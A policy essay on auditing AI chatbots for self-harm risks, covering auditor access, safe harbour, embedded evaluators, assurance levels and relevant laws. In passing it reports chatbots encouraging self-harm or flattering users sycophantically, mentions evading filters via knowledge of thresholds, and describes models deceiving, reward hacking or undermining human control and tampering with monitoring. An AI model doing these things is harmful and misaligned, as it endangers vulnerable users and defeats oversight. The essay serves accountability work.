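With support from Google, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including staff from AI companies, and identified seven types of risk from outside access. These include theft of the model, tampering, accidental exposure of sensitive material, stolen passwords and accounts that stay active after an audit ends. The researchers also rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. The ratings are only indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical.

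The ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access in their analysis, rating high for tampering, for removing safety measures and for leaving an intruder with lasting access. Read-only access to the internals rates high for theft and accidental exposure. Sending prompts and seeing test results are the least risky kinds overall, but prompts rate high as a way of getting round safety measures, and test results rate high for accidental exposure because they list a model's known weaknesses.

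The recommended protections include enclaves, passwords that expire automatically, security training and agreements on when to disclose flaws. Most are inexpensive compared with a cryptographic proof and would benefit any audit. Others, such as session logs and reviews of query patterns, make it harder to steal a model but also let the developer see what the auditor is testing, which the auditor needs to keep secret.

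Hurel and colleagues use the same three access levels but sometimes assign items to them differently. For example, they generally put system instructions at AL2 instead of AL1, so these labels can be as ambiguous as "grey-box".

Their types of access don't include users' chats either, and their definition of accidental exposure covers only information related to the model. For an audit of self-harm risks, the developer and auditor would need to add rules to protect users, covering, for example, which chats the auditor may analyse, whether anyone may read them and the smallest count the auditor may publish.

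### What a self-harm audit needs

A self-harm audit needs everything in AL1, plus the filter responses from AL2 and the filter thresholds from AL3. A developer can mix the levels this way because it doesn't have to give the same depth of access to everything. The auditor would also need counts from usage records, which none of the three levels covers.

With this combination, an auditor could measure how often the model fails, how many failures the filter catches and how often the filter acts in real use. Access to the weights would help with few of these measurements, though it could later help the auditor find out why a model doesn't respond to indirect hints.

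The same combination avoids the kinds of access most likely to lead to theft or tampering. The thresholds are sensitive because someone who knew them could try to word messages to avoid triggering the filter. But an enclave could hold the thresholds and report only how the results would change if they were raised or lowered. Users' chats need the most protection, and the auditor can answer most questions from counts without reading any chats.

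The access levels are mainly for tests before a model's release, when no usage records exist. An auditor could compare responses with the filter on and off during those 20 business days, but would have to return after the launch to see how often real users triggered it and whether they saw a banner. The auditor should also repeat the counts after each major update, because a change to the filter could make the earlier counts out of date.

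## On what terms do companies let auditors in?

A developer can refuse any of the access described so far, or attach conditions to it, unless a law requires the developer to provide it. Auditors who use only the public app or API don't have to negotiate, but they work under the same terms of service as any other customer.

### Testing without an agreement

Companies write their terms of service partly to stop people from extracting dangerous material. A self-harm audit can look just like this misuse, because the developer's filters detect only an account that keeps sending messages about suicide. Brundage and colleagues warn that these terms and their enforcement make researchers fear suspensions and lawsuits.

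A suspension can spoil a test even if the developer later lifts it. The auditor may lose an account whose memory took weeks to build. The conversations that triggered the suspension are also likely to be among the riskiest, so the chatbot may look safer than it is if the auditor has to leave them out.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise probably matters more to most auditors, because a company can close an account in seconds without going to court.

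Brundage and colleagues support protecting testers only if they follow published rules, report flaws responsibly and avoid misusing sensitive information. In a dispute, testers would have to show that they had met these conditions. Developers could offer most of this protection without a law by publishing what testing they permit, opening a reporting channel that covers many kinds of harm, and promising not to retaliate.

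Safe harbour policies are common in cybersecurity, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still asking AI companies and governments to adopt them for AI. In August, Transluce wrote its disclosure policy to account for developers that offer no safe harbour.

If a safe harbour required auditors to register their accounts, the developer would know which conversations were tests and could treat them differently. Auditors could instead leave their test plan and a list of their accounts with a university, and reveal both only if the developer suspended an account. This would fit Brundage and colleagues' proposal, which lets the parties settle afterwards whether a tester followed the rules.

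Developers have a reasonable concern about the number of tests, because if trained staff review flagged chats, thousands of simulated crises could delay their response to a real one. A safe harbour could limit how many crisis conversations an auditor runs in the app each day, with larger tests run through the API.

### Reporting a harmful reply

An auditor who reports a dangerous reply may hear nothing back. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported 20 harmful replies, and it says 19 of the reports went unanswered. Someone may have acted on those reports without responding, but the auditor can only find out by running the test again.

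Transluce generally makes security vulnerabilities public within 60 days of telling the developer, unless both agree to wait longer while the developer works on a fix. It sets no deadline for failures in mental health conversations, which it classes as behavioural flaws. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer of these flaws first, based on whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether keeping the flaw private would protect the public.

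When a chatbot encourages self-harm, publishing the finding promptly usually helps, because parents who know about the problem can choose another product or pay closer attention.

Transluce may also keep some of its examples private to check whether a fix worked. Suppose an auditor finds 40 prompts that often produce harmful replies and reports a random 20 of them. If the updated chatbot gives harmful replies in 5% of runs with the reported prompts and 50% of runs with the others, the developer has probably corrected the reported examples without fixing the underlying weakness.

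Under Transluce's policy, developers that offer no safe harbour or have retaliated against testers may get no advance warning. This gives developers a small incentive to treat testers better. But when Transluce has privileged access, a confidentiality agreement can prevent it from following the policy.

### What auditors signed in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. One excerpt requires the assessor to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything from the work. Another defines the assessor's own results and the contract's terms as confidential information. An assessor bound by both would need permission even to disclose those terms.

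A third, more permissive excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on publicly available versions of OpenAI's technology. Other confidential information becomes free to use after two years, unless it is a trade secret. Under a clause like this, an auditor could publish a test of whether the public ChatGPT encourages self-harm, but would need approval to publish the same test of an unreleased model.

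OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Apollo Research have published reports after such a review. But the approval clause doesn't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing, so auditors have to trust the company not to block a report because it is embarrassing.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. This removes the most obvious incentive to write a favourable report, but an assessor may still hope for another contract or early access to the next model.

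By September 2026, OpenAI was describing somewhat different terms, under which developers would get time to fix findings before publication and could request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI also wanted assessors to use grey-box access to test its safeguards, including whether these stop models from giving people significant help with cyberattacks or biological threats.

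Giving developers time to fix a flaw before it is published is easier to justify when publication would help an attacker. When the flaw is that a chatbot encourages self-harm, a delay mainly keeps users and their families uninformed. An agreement could set a date after which the auditor may publish even if the developer hasn't finished the fix. Transluce's 60-day period for security flaws would be a generous upper limit.

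### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' conclusions.

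OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. The table compares the main terms.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad: safety practices and commitments, incidents, and the alignment of models and training | Specific questions agreed with each assessor |
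| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, records and systems |
| Money | Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions and delays |
| Describing the limits | METR may say whether Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo Research and Transluce may explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

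Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious people or competitors. Its solution is to show the material to evaluators, who then publish their evidence and reasoning.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&amp;D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large report from this arrangement, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

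METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that they are relying on METR's judgement for much of the assessment. They couldn't have known this if the contract had also barred METR from disclosing the redactions. A self-harm audit should need fewer such redactions. A developer might have good reason to keep a filter's threshold private, but publishing how often the filter missed suicidal users wouldn't help a competitor build a better model.

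Six people from Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research explains that OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence but can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

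This last restriction could matter a great deal in a self-harm audit. Before the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. An embedded assessor might have heard this in conversation long before finding a document that proved it. Under Apollo Research's terms, the assessor could have investigated the testers' doubts immediately but couldn't have reported them on the testers' word alone.

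Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work starting in early December 2026. OpenAI must approve the staff and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. At least one of the models it examines is for internal use only, and Transluce can't publish results about such models. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

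METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

### Does any of this cover self-harm?

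None of the four published scopes for assessments at OpenAI covers self-harm or users' wellbeing. The company says its initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use, before public release. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine human control, and METR and Goodfire will examine training and monitoring.

Transluce's pilot comes closest to covering self-harm, because it will review OpenAI's internal tests for manipulation as well as deception and reward hacking. Pressuring a lonely user to keep talking could count as manipulation. But a model can miss a hint of suicidal intent, or help with a farewell note, without manipulating anyone. The pilot includes transcripts from training and evaluation runs, which can't show how the app responded to real users.

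Anthropic's commitment is broad enough to include self-harm. Amodei said that evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, which could include its safeguards for users in crisis. But METR's first report under the arrangement was about a very different risk, and an audit of crisis conversations would also need clinicians.

Companies have reasons to begin with audits for loss of control. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is too late, because a dangerous model could already have caused harm inside the company. Most self-harm risks appear after launch, so auditors studying them have less urgent need for access during training. But the paper also points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model. An embedded assessor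 could check whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's crisis monitoring covers every version of the app, and how staff respond when it flags someone.

For now, the agreements behind Transluce's mental health study are a better model for a self-harm audit than any of these.

### How independent are the assessors?

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that OpenAI's programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects to the narrow scopes and the lack of access to internal Slack messages. She says only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

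OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. These are fair points about a first attempt, but they don't address the complaint about Altman's promise, and Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like".

An employee who has seen something worrying may not want to discuss it with assessors if the company will find out. A better rule would let assessors speak to anyone in confidence but still require them to protect trade secrets and confirm a claim before publishing it.

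Anthropic's arrangement has also drawn criticism. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed accountants' conflict-of-interest rules.

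METR's report on Anthropic is some evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, since an evaluator that only wanted to please the company might have said less about the redactions. But Gyges is right about authority, because an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement with its evaluator, while a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

Developers sometimes refuse access. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, even though the institute had worked with the company before. Auditors who need access to a developer's next model therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if it doesn't pay them.

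### Minimum conditions and levels of assurance

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, publishes a standard called AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). The forum's founding members include METR, Transluce and AVERI, the organisation behind *Frontier AI Auditing*.

Brundage and colleagues cite the standard for several conditions that bear on a self-harm audit:

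- The developer's payment can't depend on the results.
- The evaluator discloses conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.
- The evaluator chooses its own methods and decides what counts as a failure.
- Readers learn who did the evaluation, what it covered, and any limits on access or publication.

The third condition would stop a developer from insisting that a reply passes whenever it includes a helpline number. The fourth would let readers see whether the auditor had tested the app or only the API.

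AEF-1 sets minimum conditions, and an auditor can report under it without deep access. Transluce will use the standard to document its pilot at OpenAI, despite the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. AEF-1 comes from evaluators, who cannot make a developer accept it.

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit, whereas the access levels AL1 to AL3 describe only what the auditor receives. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

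| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, or deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sampled areas, or sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
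| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the two higher levels unachievable at the time.

At AAL-1, an auditor can turn safety filters on and off but has to accept much of what the company says about itself. At AAL-2, the auditor can see information about past incidents, interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests. For example, the auditor could rerun part of Anthropic's test of long conversations about suicide and see whether Claude Opus 4.5 really responds appropriately 86% of the time. The auditor would also check that the tested model is the one the public uses.

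Even AAL-1 would be expensive for many groups that test chatbots for self-harm risks. The McGill team spent only about $42 on API fees, not counting the researchers' time. If deeper audits cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, few organisations could afford them without outside funding.

Vague safety claims also make audits difficult at any of these levels, because part of an auditor's job is to check those claims. Brundage and colleagues found that companies' policies only partly covered the category of risk that includes self-harm, and that many of their safeguard claims were vague. An auditor can't verify a promise to "support users in distress" until somebody defines what that means. A claim that the app acknowledges suicidal intent in at least 95% of a specified set of conversations would be much easier to test.

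### Where the comparison with financial audit breaks down

Financial auditors regularly examine secret information and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on. Their profession has developed many of the rules that AI auditing lacks. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets auditing standards, inspects auditors' work and can revoke their registration. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

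Under accounting standards, auditors can qualify their opinion or decline to give one when a company withholds evidence. Similarly, someone auditing a chatbot who is refused a filter's records should report that the developer's claims about the filter are unconfirmed, rather than leave the filter out of the report.

Accountants have another reason to be careful, because investors may sue them over a negligent audit. But AI auditors are much smaller than the companies they examine. If a family could sue a nonprofit for millions after it wrongly described a chatbot as safe, the nonprofit might refuse to audit the riskiest products. Brundage and colleagues favour limited legal protection, but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor responsible.

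US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to rotate off after five years, to keep the auditor from getting too close to the client. Other common safeguards include a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client, and a cap on the share of an audit firm's income that comes from one client, typically 10% or 15%. AI auditors would struggle to meet these rules now. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, and METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

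The rules for accountants haven't always worked either. Companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, so the auditors have a reason to keep them happy. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as failures in which auditors depended heavily on a few large clients. They want AAL-3 audits to be funded by a source other than the developer, such as insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator. An insurer that had to pay for lawsuits over a chatbot's replies would want an auditor who found problems early.

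A financial auditor can also ask a bank to confirm how much money a company has, but nobody outside a chatbot's developer has a complete record of its users' chats, so an auditor can't check a count of missed crises in the same way. Accountants have detailed rules for recording a sale, while the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study often disagreed about what makes a good reply to a suicidal user.

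A financial audit covers a period that has already ended, but a developer can change a chatbot's filter the day after an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions lapse when the conditions behind them change. For a self-harm audit, those conditions would include the model, the system instructions, the filter's threshold and the rules for showing a crisis banner. The developer would have to tell the auditor whenever one of these changed.

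Financial auditors promise much less than the absence of fraud, though many people believe a clean audit guarantees it. The same misunderstanding about chatbot audits could be dangerous. A parent who sees that an outside body has audited a chatbot may assume it is safe for a suicidal teenager, even if the auditor examined only whether the model deceives its developer.

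## What does the law require?

A company that lets auditors in voluntarily can also end their access. A legal duty would remove that choice, but most laws on chatbots and self-harm require less than an audit. They require a company to keep a crisis protocol, report some figures or answer a regulator's questions. A company could do all of this while its chatbot kept missing hints of suicidal intent, because these laws don't require independent testing.

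| What the company must do | Main example | Status in December 2026 | What outsiders gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a crisis protocol | California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A published promise they can test the app against |
| Report figures | SB 243's annual reports | Reports begin in July 2027 | Yearly totals of crisis referrals |
| Answer a regulator | The Federal Trade Commission's orders | Sent in September 2025 | Nothing until the regulator publishes |
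| Undergo an independent audit | California's SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026, first audits due by January 2029 | A summary of the auditor's report |
| Open data to researchers | The EU's Digital Services Act | In force for very large platforms and search engines | Data for approved research projects |

### California's protocol law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines by what they can do, such as meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition therefore probably includes some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions, as Eichen and Leong point out in *Adam's Law* (2026).

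A company can't offer such a chatbot in California without a protocol for preventing content that involves suicide or self-harm. The chatbot must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish details of the protocol on its website. An auditor can check whether the chatbot follows the published details, but the law doesn't specify how often the protocol has to work.

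From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to a summary by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), they will report how many crisis referrals they issued and describe their protocols. The number of referrals doesn't measure what share of users with suicidal thoughts received one. For example, two chatbots could each report 50,000 referrals, each to a different user, when 60,000 users of the first and 500,000 users of the second had expressed suicidal thoughts. The first would have reached up to 83% of those users, and the second at most 10%.

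An earlier version of the bill would have required more useful numbers. According to a California Legislature analysis, companies would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. Those figures would still have left out every user whose distress the company failed to detect. That version also required regular audits by an independent third party, which could have looked for the missed cases, but the final law does not require audits.

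### An audit for chatbots that children use

California added an audit requirement with SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, and most of its duties begin that July. Companies that allow users under 18 will have to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. If they rely only on public benchmarks, they must explain why they ran no other tests.

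The law also requires a company to take reasonable measures to prevent its chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm, discouraging the child from confiding in a suitable adult, or flattering the child excessively. An auditor could turn these behaviours into test criteria fairly easily. However, a single harmful reply wouldn't prove that the company had broken the law, because its measures might still have been reasonable.

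Under the enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must have an existing chatbot audited by January 1, 2029, and every two years after that. It also needs an audit before it releases a substantial modification, but only if its own risk assessment shows that the change increases the risk to children. A company that overlooked a problem, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's sycophancy, could conclude that it didn't need an audit.

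Auditors will have a right to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for their work. This could include a filter's thresholds, internal test results and records of what happened after the filter flagged a child. Auditors would learn much more from these than from black-box testing of the public app, which provides none of them.

The law's audit section doesn't mention access to the model. It defines the audit as an assessment of the company's "internal controls, processes, and systems", and the auditor must describe the tests that the company ran on its safeguards. It doesn't require the auditor to send the chatbot any messages. An auditor could still test the public app. The auditor could also ask for a version with the filter off, but the company could refuse.

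The duty also falls on the company that offers the chatbot, which may have rented the model from a developer. Such a company might have good records of its own crisis banner but none of how the developer trained the model.

Most of what the auditor finds will stay private. The company has 30 business days to send a summary to California's attorney general and 90 days to post a "high-level summary" on its website. If an auditor delivered a report on the deadline, parents might not read about it until April 2029, more than two and a half years after Newsom signed the law. The attorney general can request the full report for cause, but the company may redact trade secrets, and the report remains confidential. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill required annual audits and let qualified researchers see the reports.

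Companies that keep children off their chatbots are exempt from the audit and only have to check users' ages and explain how they do it. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audit until 2032, an exemption that probably covers many makers of companion apps.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue when a child suffers actual harm because a company lacked the required safeguards, but they can't sue over a skipped audit.

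### Who may call themselves an auditor

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. The registry must open by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The first chatbot audits are due by the same date, so companies that finish early could use an unregistered auditor.

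The digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes rules against financial or employment ties that could impair an auditor's independence. Registered auditors can't seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final rule is much weaker than the waiting periods common in financial auditing.

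Another new law, SB 813, sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI systems. Connecticut and Virginia already have laws of this kind, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). These laws help establish who is qualified to audit, but an auditor also needs a law such as SB 1119 that requires a company to accept an audit.

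### Other states and the federal government

Other states have mostly chosen protocols, disclosures and age checks. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to have a protocol for users' suicidal thoughts. Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for publicly available conversational AI. A bill in the Utah Legislature would require annual reports and let a state office investigate companies.

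McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their main products. An exemption for general-purpose assistants would exclude the chatbots that most people use.

In December 2025, state Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asking for far more than these laws require. They asked the companies to commit by January 16, 2026 to a list of safeguards, including independent audits that regulators could review. They also wanted academics and civil society groups to be able to test systems before release without retaliation and publish without the company's approval. OpenAI's published contract excerpts from the same year required its written approval for publication.

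The letter can't compel companies to do any of this. It warned that harmful replies might already break laws on defective products, unfair business practices and children's privacy, so ignoring it would increase a company's risk of being sued. But a researcher who was refused access couldn't use the letter to demand it in court.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to answer its questions. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. They had 45 days to respond, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*.

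The FTC issued the orders under a power meant for broad studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. The orders may have produced internal test results that no outside auditor has seen, but the companies wrote the answers and the public can't read them. DLA Piper (2025) notes that such studies often take years to produce a public report. By then, the companies may have replaced their models several times.

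CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported a further FTC investigation in late September 2026. An investigation can lead to enforcement, but it gives access to the regulator's staff, not to independent auditors.

Congress is considering several bills. In June 2026, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which would create a national framework for children's use of chatbots (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A Senate committee has also advanced four child-safety proposals, some about chatbots, that compete with a package the House passed. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early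 January 2027 will lapse.

### What lawsuits bring out

A lawsuit can reveal records that neither a protocol law nor a public test would. During discovery in a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, question its employees under oath, and ask to inspect, test or sample its electronic records. A family suing over a suicide could use discovery to get the filter's logs, the results of tests before launch, and messages in which staff discussed whether the product was ready.

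Courts can also order very large disclosures. In November 2025, a judge in news publishers' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. An auditor could learn a great deal about self-harm risks from a sample of that size. But the publishers wanted evidence about their articles, and material disclosed in one case doesn't normally become available for unrelated research.

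Discovery comes late because someone must first suffer harm, and the family must then find the chats and sue. The company will often ask the judge to dismiss the case before handing over much. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son that February. The judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, and the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence.

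Even when a case continues, judges often restrict who may read the documents, and each side selects the ones that help its argument. The Raine family and OpenAI have both used the same chats to support opposite accounts.

SB 1119 should make some evidence easier to find. From July 2027, a company that has warned a parent about an imminent risk, or that knows a child has seriously self-harmed, must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Families will no longer depend entirely on what they can recover from a child's phone.

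### Europe, Australia and Canada

Two European Union laws cover different parts of the problem. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that arise from a model's capabilities and reach. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 gives developers one way to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce these duties.

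Under the code, developers should give outside evaluators appropriate access to test for systemic risks. Exceptions include models that the developer can show are at least as safe as one already assessed. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

Encouragement of self-harm isn't on that list, but the code gives public mental health as an example of what developers should consider when they look for other systemic risks. A developer with more than a million users a week showing signs of suicidal planning could reasonably include encouragement of self-harm among those risks. If the developer didn't, outside evaluators would have no clear right under the code to test for it.

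The Digital Services Act gives auditors much broader access than SB 1119 does, but it was written for online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. Approved researchers can also request internal data to study systemic risks, which include serious harm to users' mental well-being and to children.

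A stand-alone chatbot doesn't fit easily into either category. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold, and the Commission said it was assessing whether the law's strictest rules should apply. If a designation covered only search, researchers might get data on how ChatGPT answers a query about suicide statistics but not on the long personal conversations where the risk is greater. The law applies more clearly to a chatbot that is part of a designated platform, such as Grok on X. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok's use there in January 2026.

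The UK's Online Safety Act has a similar gap. It covers search services and services where users share content with each other. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in 2024 that chatbots can qualify as either, but one that only talks privately with a user and doesn't search the web may fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap. Ofcom can demand information from the companies it regulates and audit them, but outside researchers can't use those powers. A separate 2025 law lets ministers create a scheme for researchers' access through further regulations.

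Since March 2026, Australia's industry codes have required AI companion services to protect children from material about suicide and self-harm. The country's eSafety Commissioner had already sent legal notices to four companion-chatbot companies in October 2025, asking how they keep children safe. As with the FTC's orders, companies respond to these notices with their own accounts of their safeguards.

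The McGill team based its audit on the categories of harm in Canada's Bill C-34. Auditors can borrow a legal definition even if they have no right of access, and doing so makes their choice of test harder to dismiss as arbitrary.

### Should access be compulsory?

The main argument for requiring access by law is that companies can otherwise refuse it, and those with poor safeguards have the most reason to do so. Even Transluce got special access from only three of the eight developers whose models it tested. A legal duty to provide access would let an auditor compare all eight on the same terms, and would prevent a company from ending the audit when the findings became embarrassing.

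Compulsion would also help with timing, because an auditor with a standing right of access could examine a filter before anyone had died.

Companies object that audits would expose trade secrets. *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), from California's chamber of commerce and its allies, raised concerns in April about protecting sensitive business information. The concern is reasonable for model weights and training methods, but much weaker for the number of suicidal users that a filter missed. SB 1119 lets companies keep documents on their premises and restrict note-taking. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that objects to a researcher's request because of trade secrets has to propose another way to provide the data. California could adopt the same rule so that companies couldn't cite trade secrets to refuse access outright.

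Users' privacy is a more serious objection, because people who confided in a chatbot never agreed to let an auditor read their messages. A law that gave auditors unrestricted access to chats could also discourage people from talking about suicide. A law could instead require companies to run an auditor's approved queries and return only counts, and let auditors read chats only if users consent. SB 1119's rule on preserving conversations involves a similar trade-off, since the records that help a grieving family would also be very damaging if they leaked.

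Cost matters most for small companies, and opponents of SB 1119 raised concerns about the burden on startups, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Brundage and colleagues put their most basic audit at $300,000 to $600,000. At $600,000, an audit every two years would cost 0.06% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year and 15% for a startup that brings in $2 million.

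The exemption in SB 1119 is therefore understandable, but a small company's chatbot can be just as dangerous to the person using it. A cheaper rule could require exempt companies to let outsiders test their public apps without suspending the testers' accounts. Outsiders would pay for these tests themselves, as the McGill team did.

CalChamber also argued that there are too few AI auditors. The 2029 deadline gives the profession time to grow, and guaranteed work should attract more people to it. A shortage of the right skills is a more likely problem. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements under certain conditions, so accounting firms may find it easy to enter the market. They know how to check whether a company follows its procedures, but they would need clinicians to judge a chatbot's reply to a suicidal teenager.

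The most convincing objection to SB 1119 as it stands is that audits will become box-ticking. A company's protocol might be to show a helpline number whenever its filter scores a message above 90%. An auditor could confirm from the records that the helpline number appeared in 99.9% of those cases and report excellent compliance. But the filter might still score most indirect hints of self-harm below 90%, and the auditor would have to write some hints and send them to the chatbot to find out.

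A law could reduce this risk by requiring auditors to run their own tests on the live product and publish the failure rates, the number of conversations, and any limits on access. It could also let other researchers see the full reports in confidence, as the earlier version of SB 1119 did. Because a company chooses and pays its auditor, review by researchers with no stake in the contract would be a useful check.

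Some opponents think states should not be setting these rules. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told California that its auditing laws could further fragment the rules while national and international standards were still developing. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns of a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children. SB 1119 partly addresses this concern by accepting an audit done for another law if its scope is substantially similar. OpenAI supported both of California's auditing laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Yet WilmerHale reports that leading AI executives met President Trump in the same month to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation.

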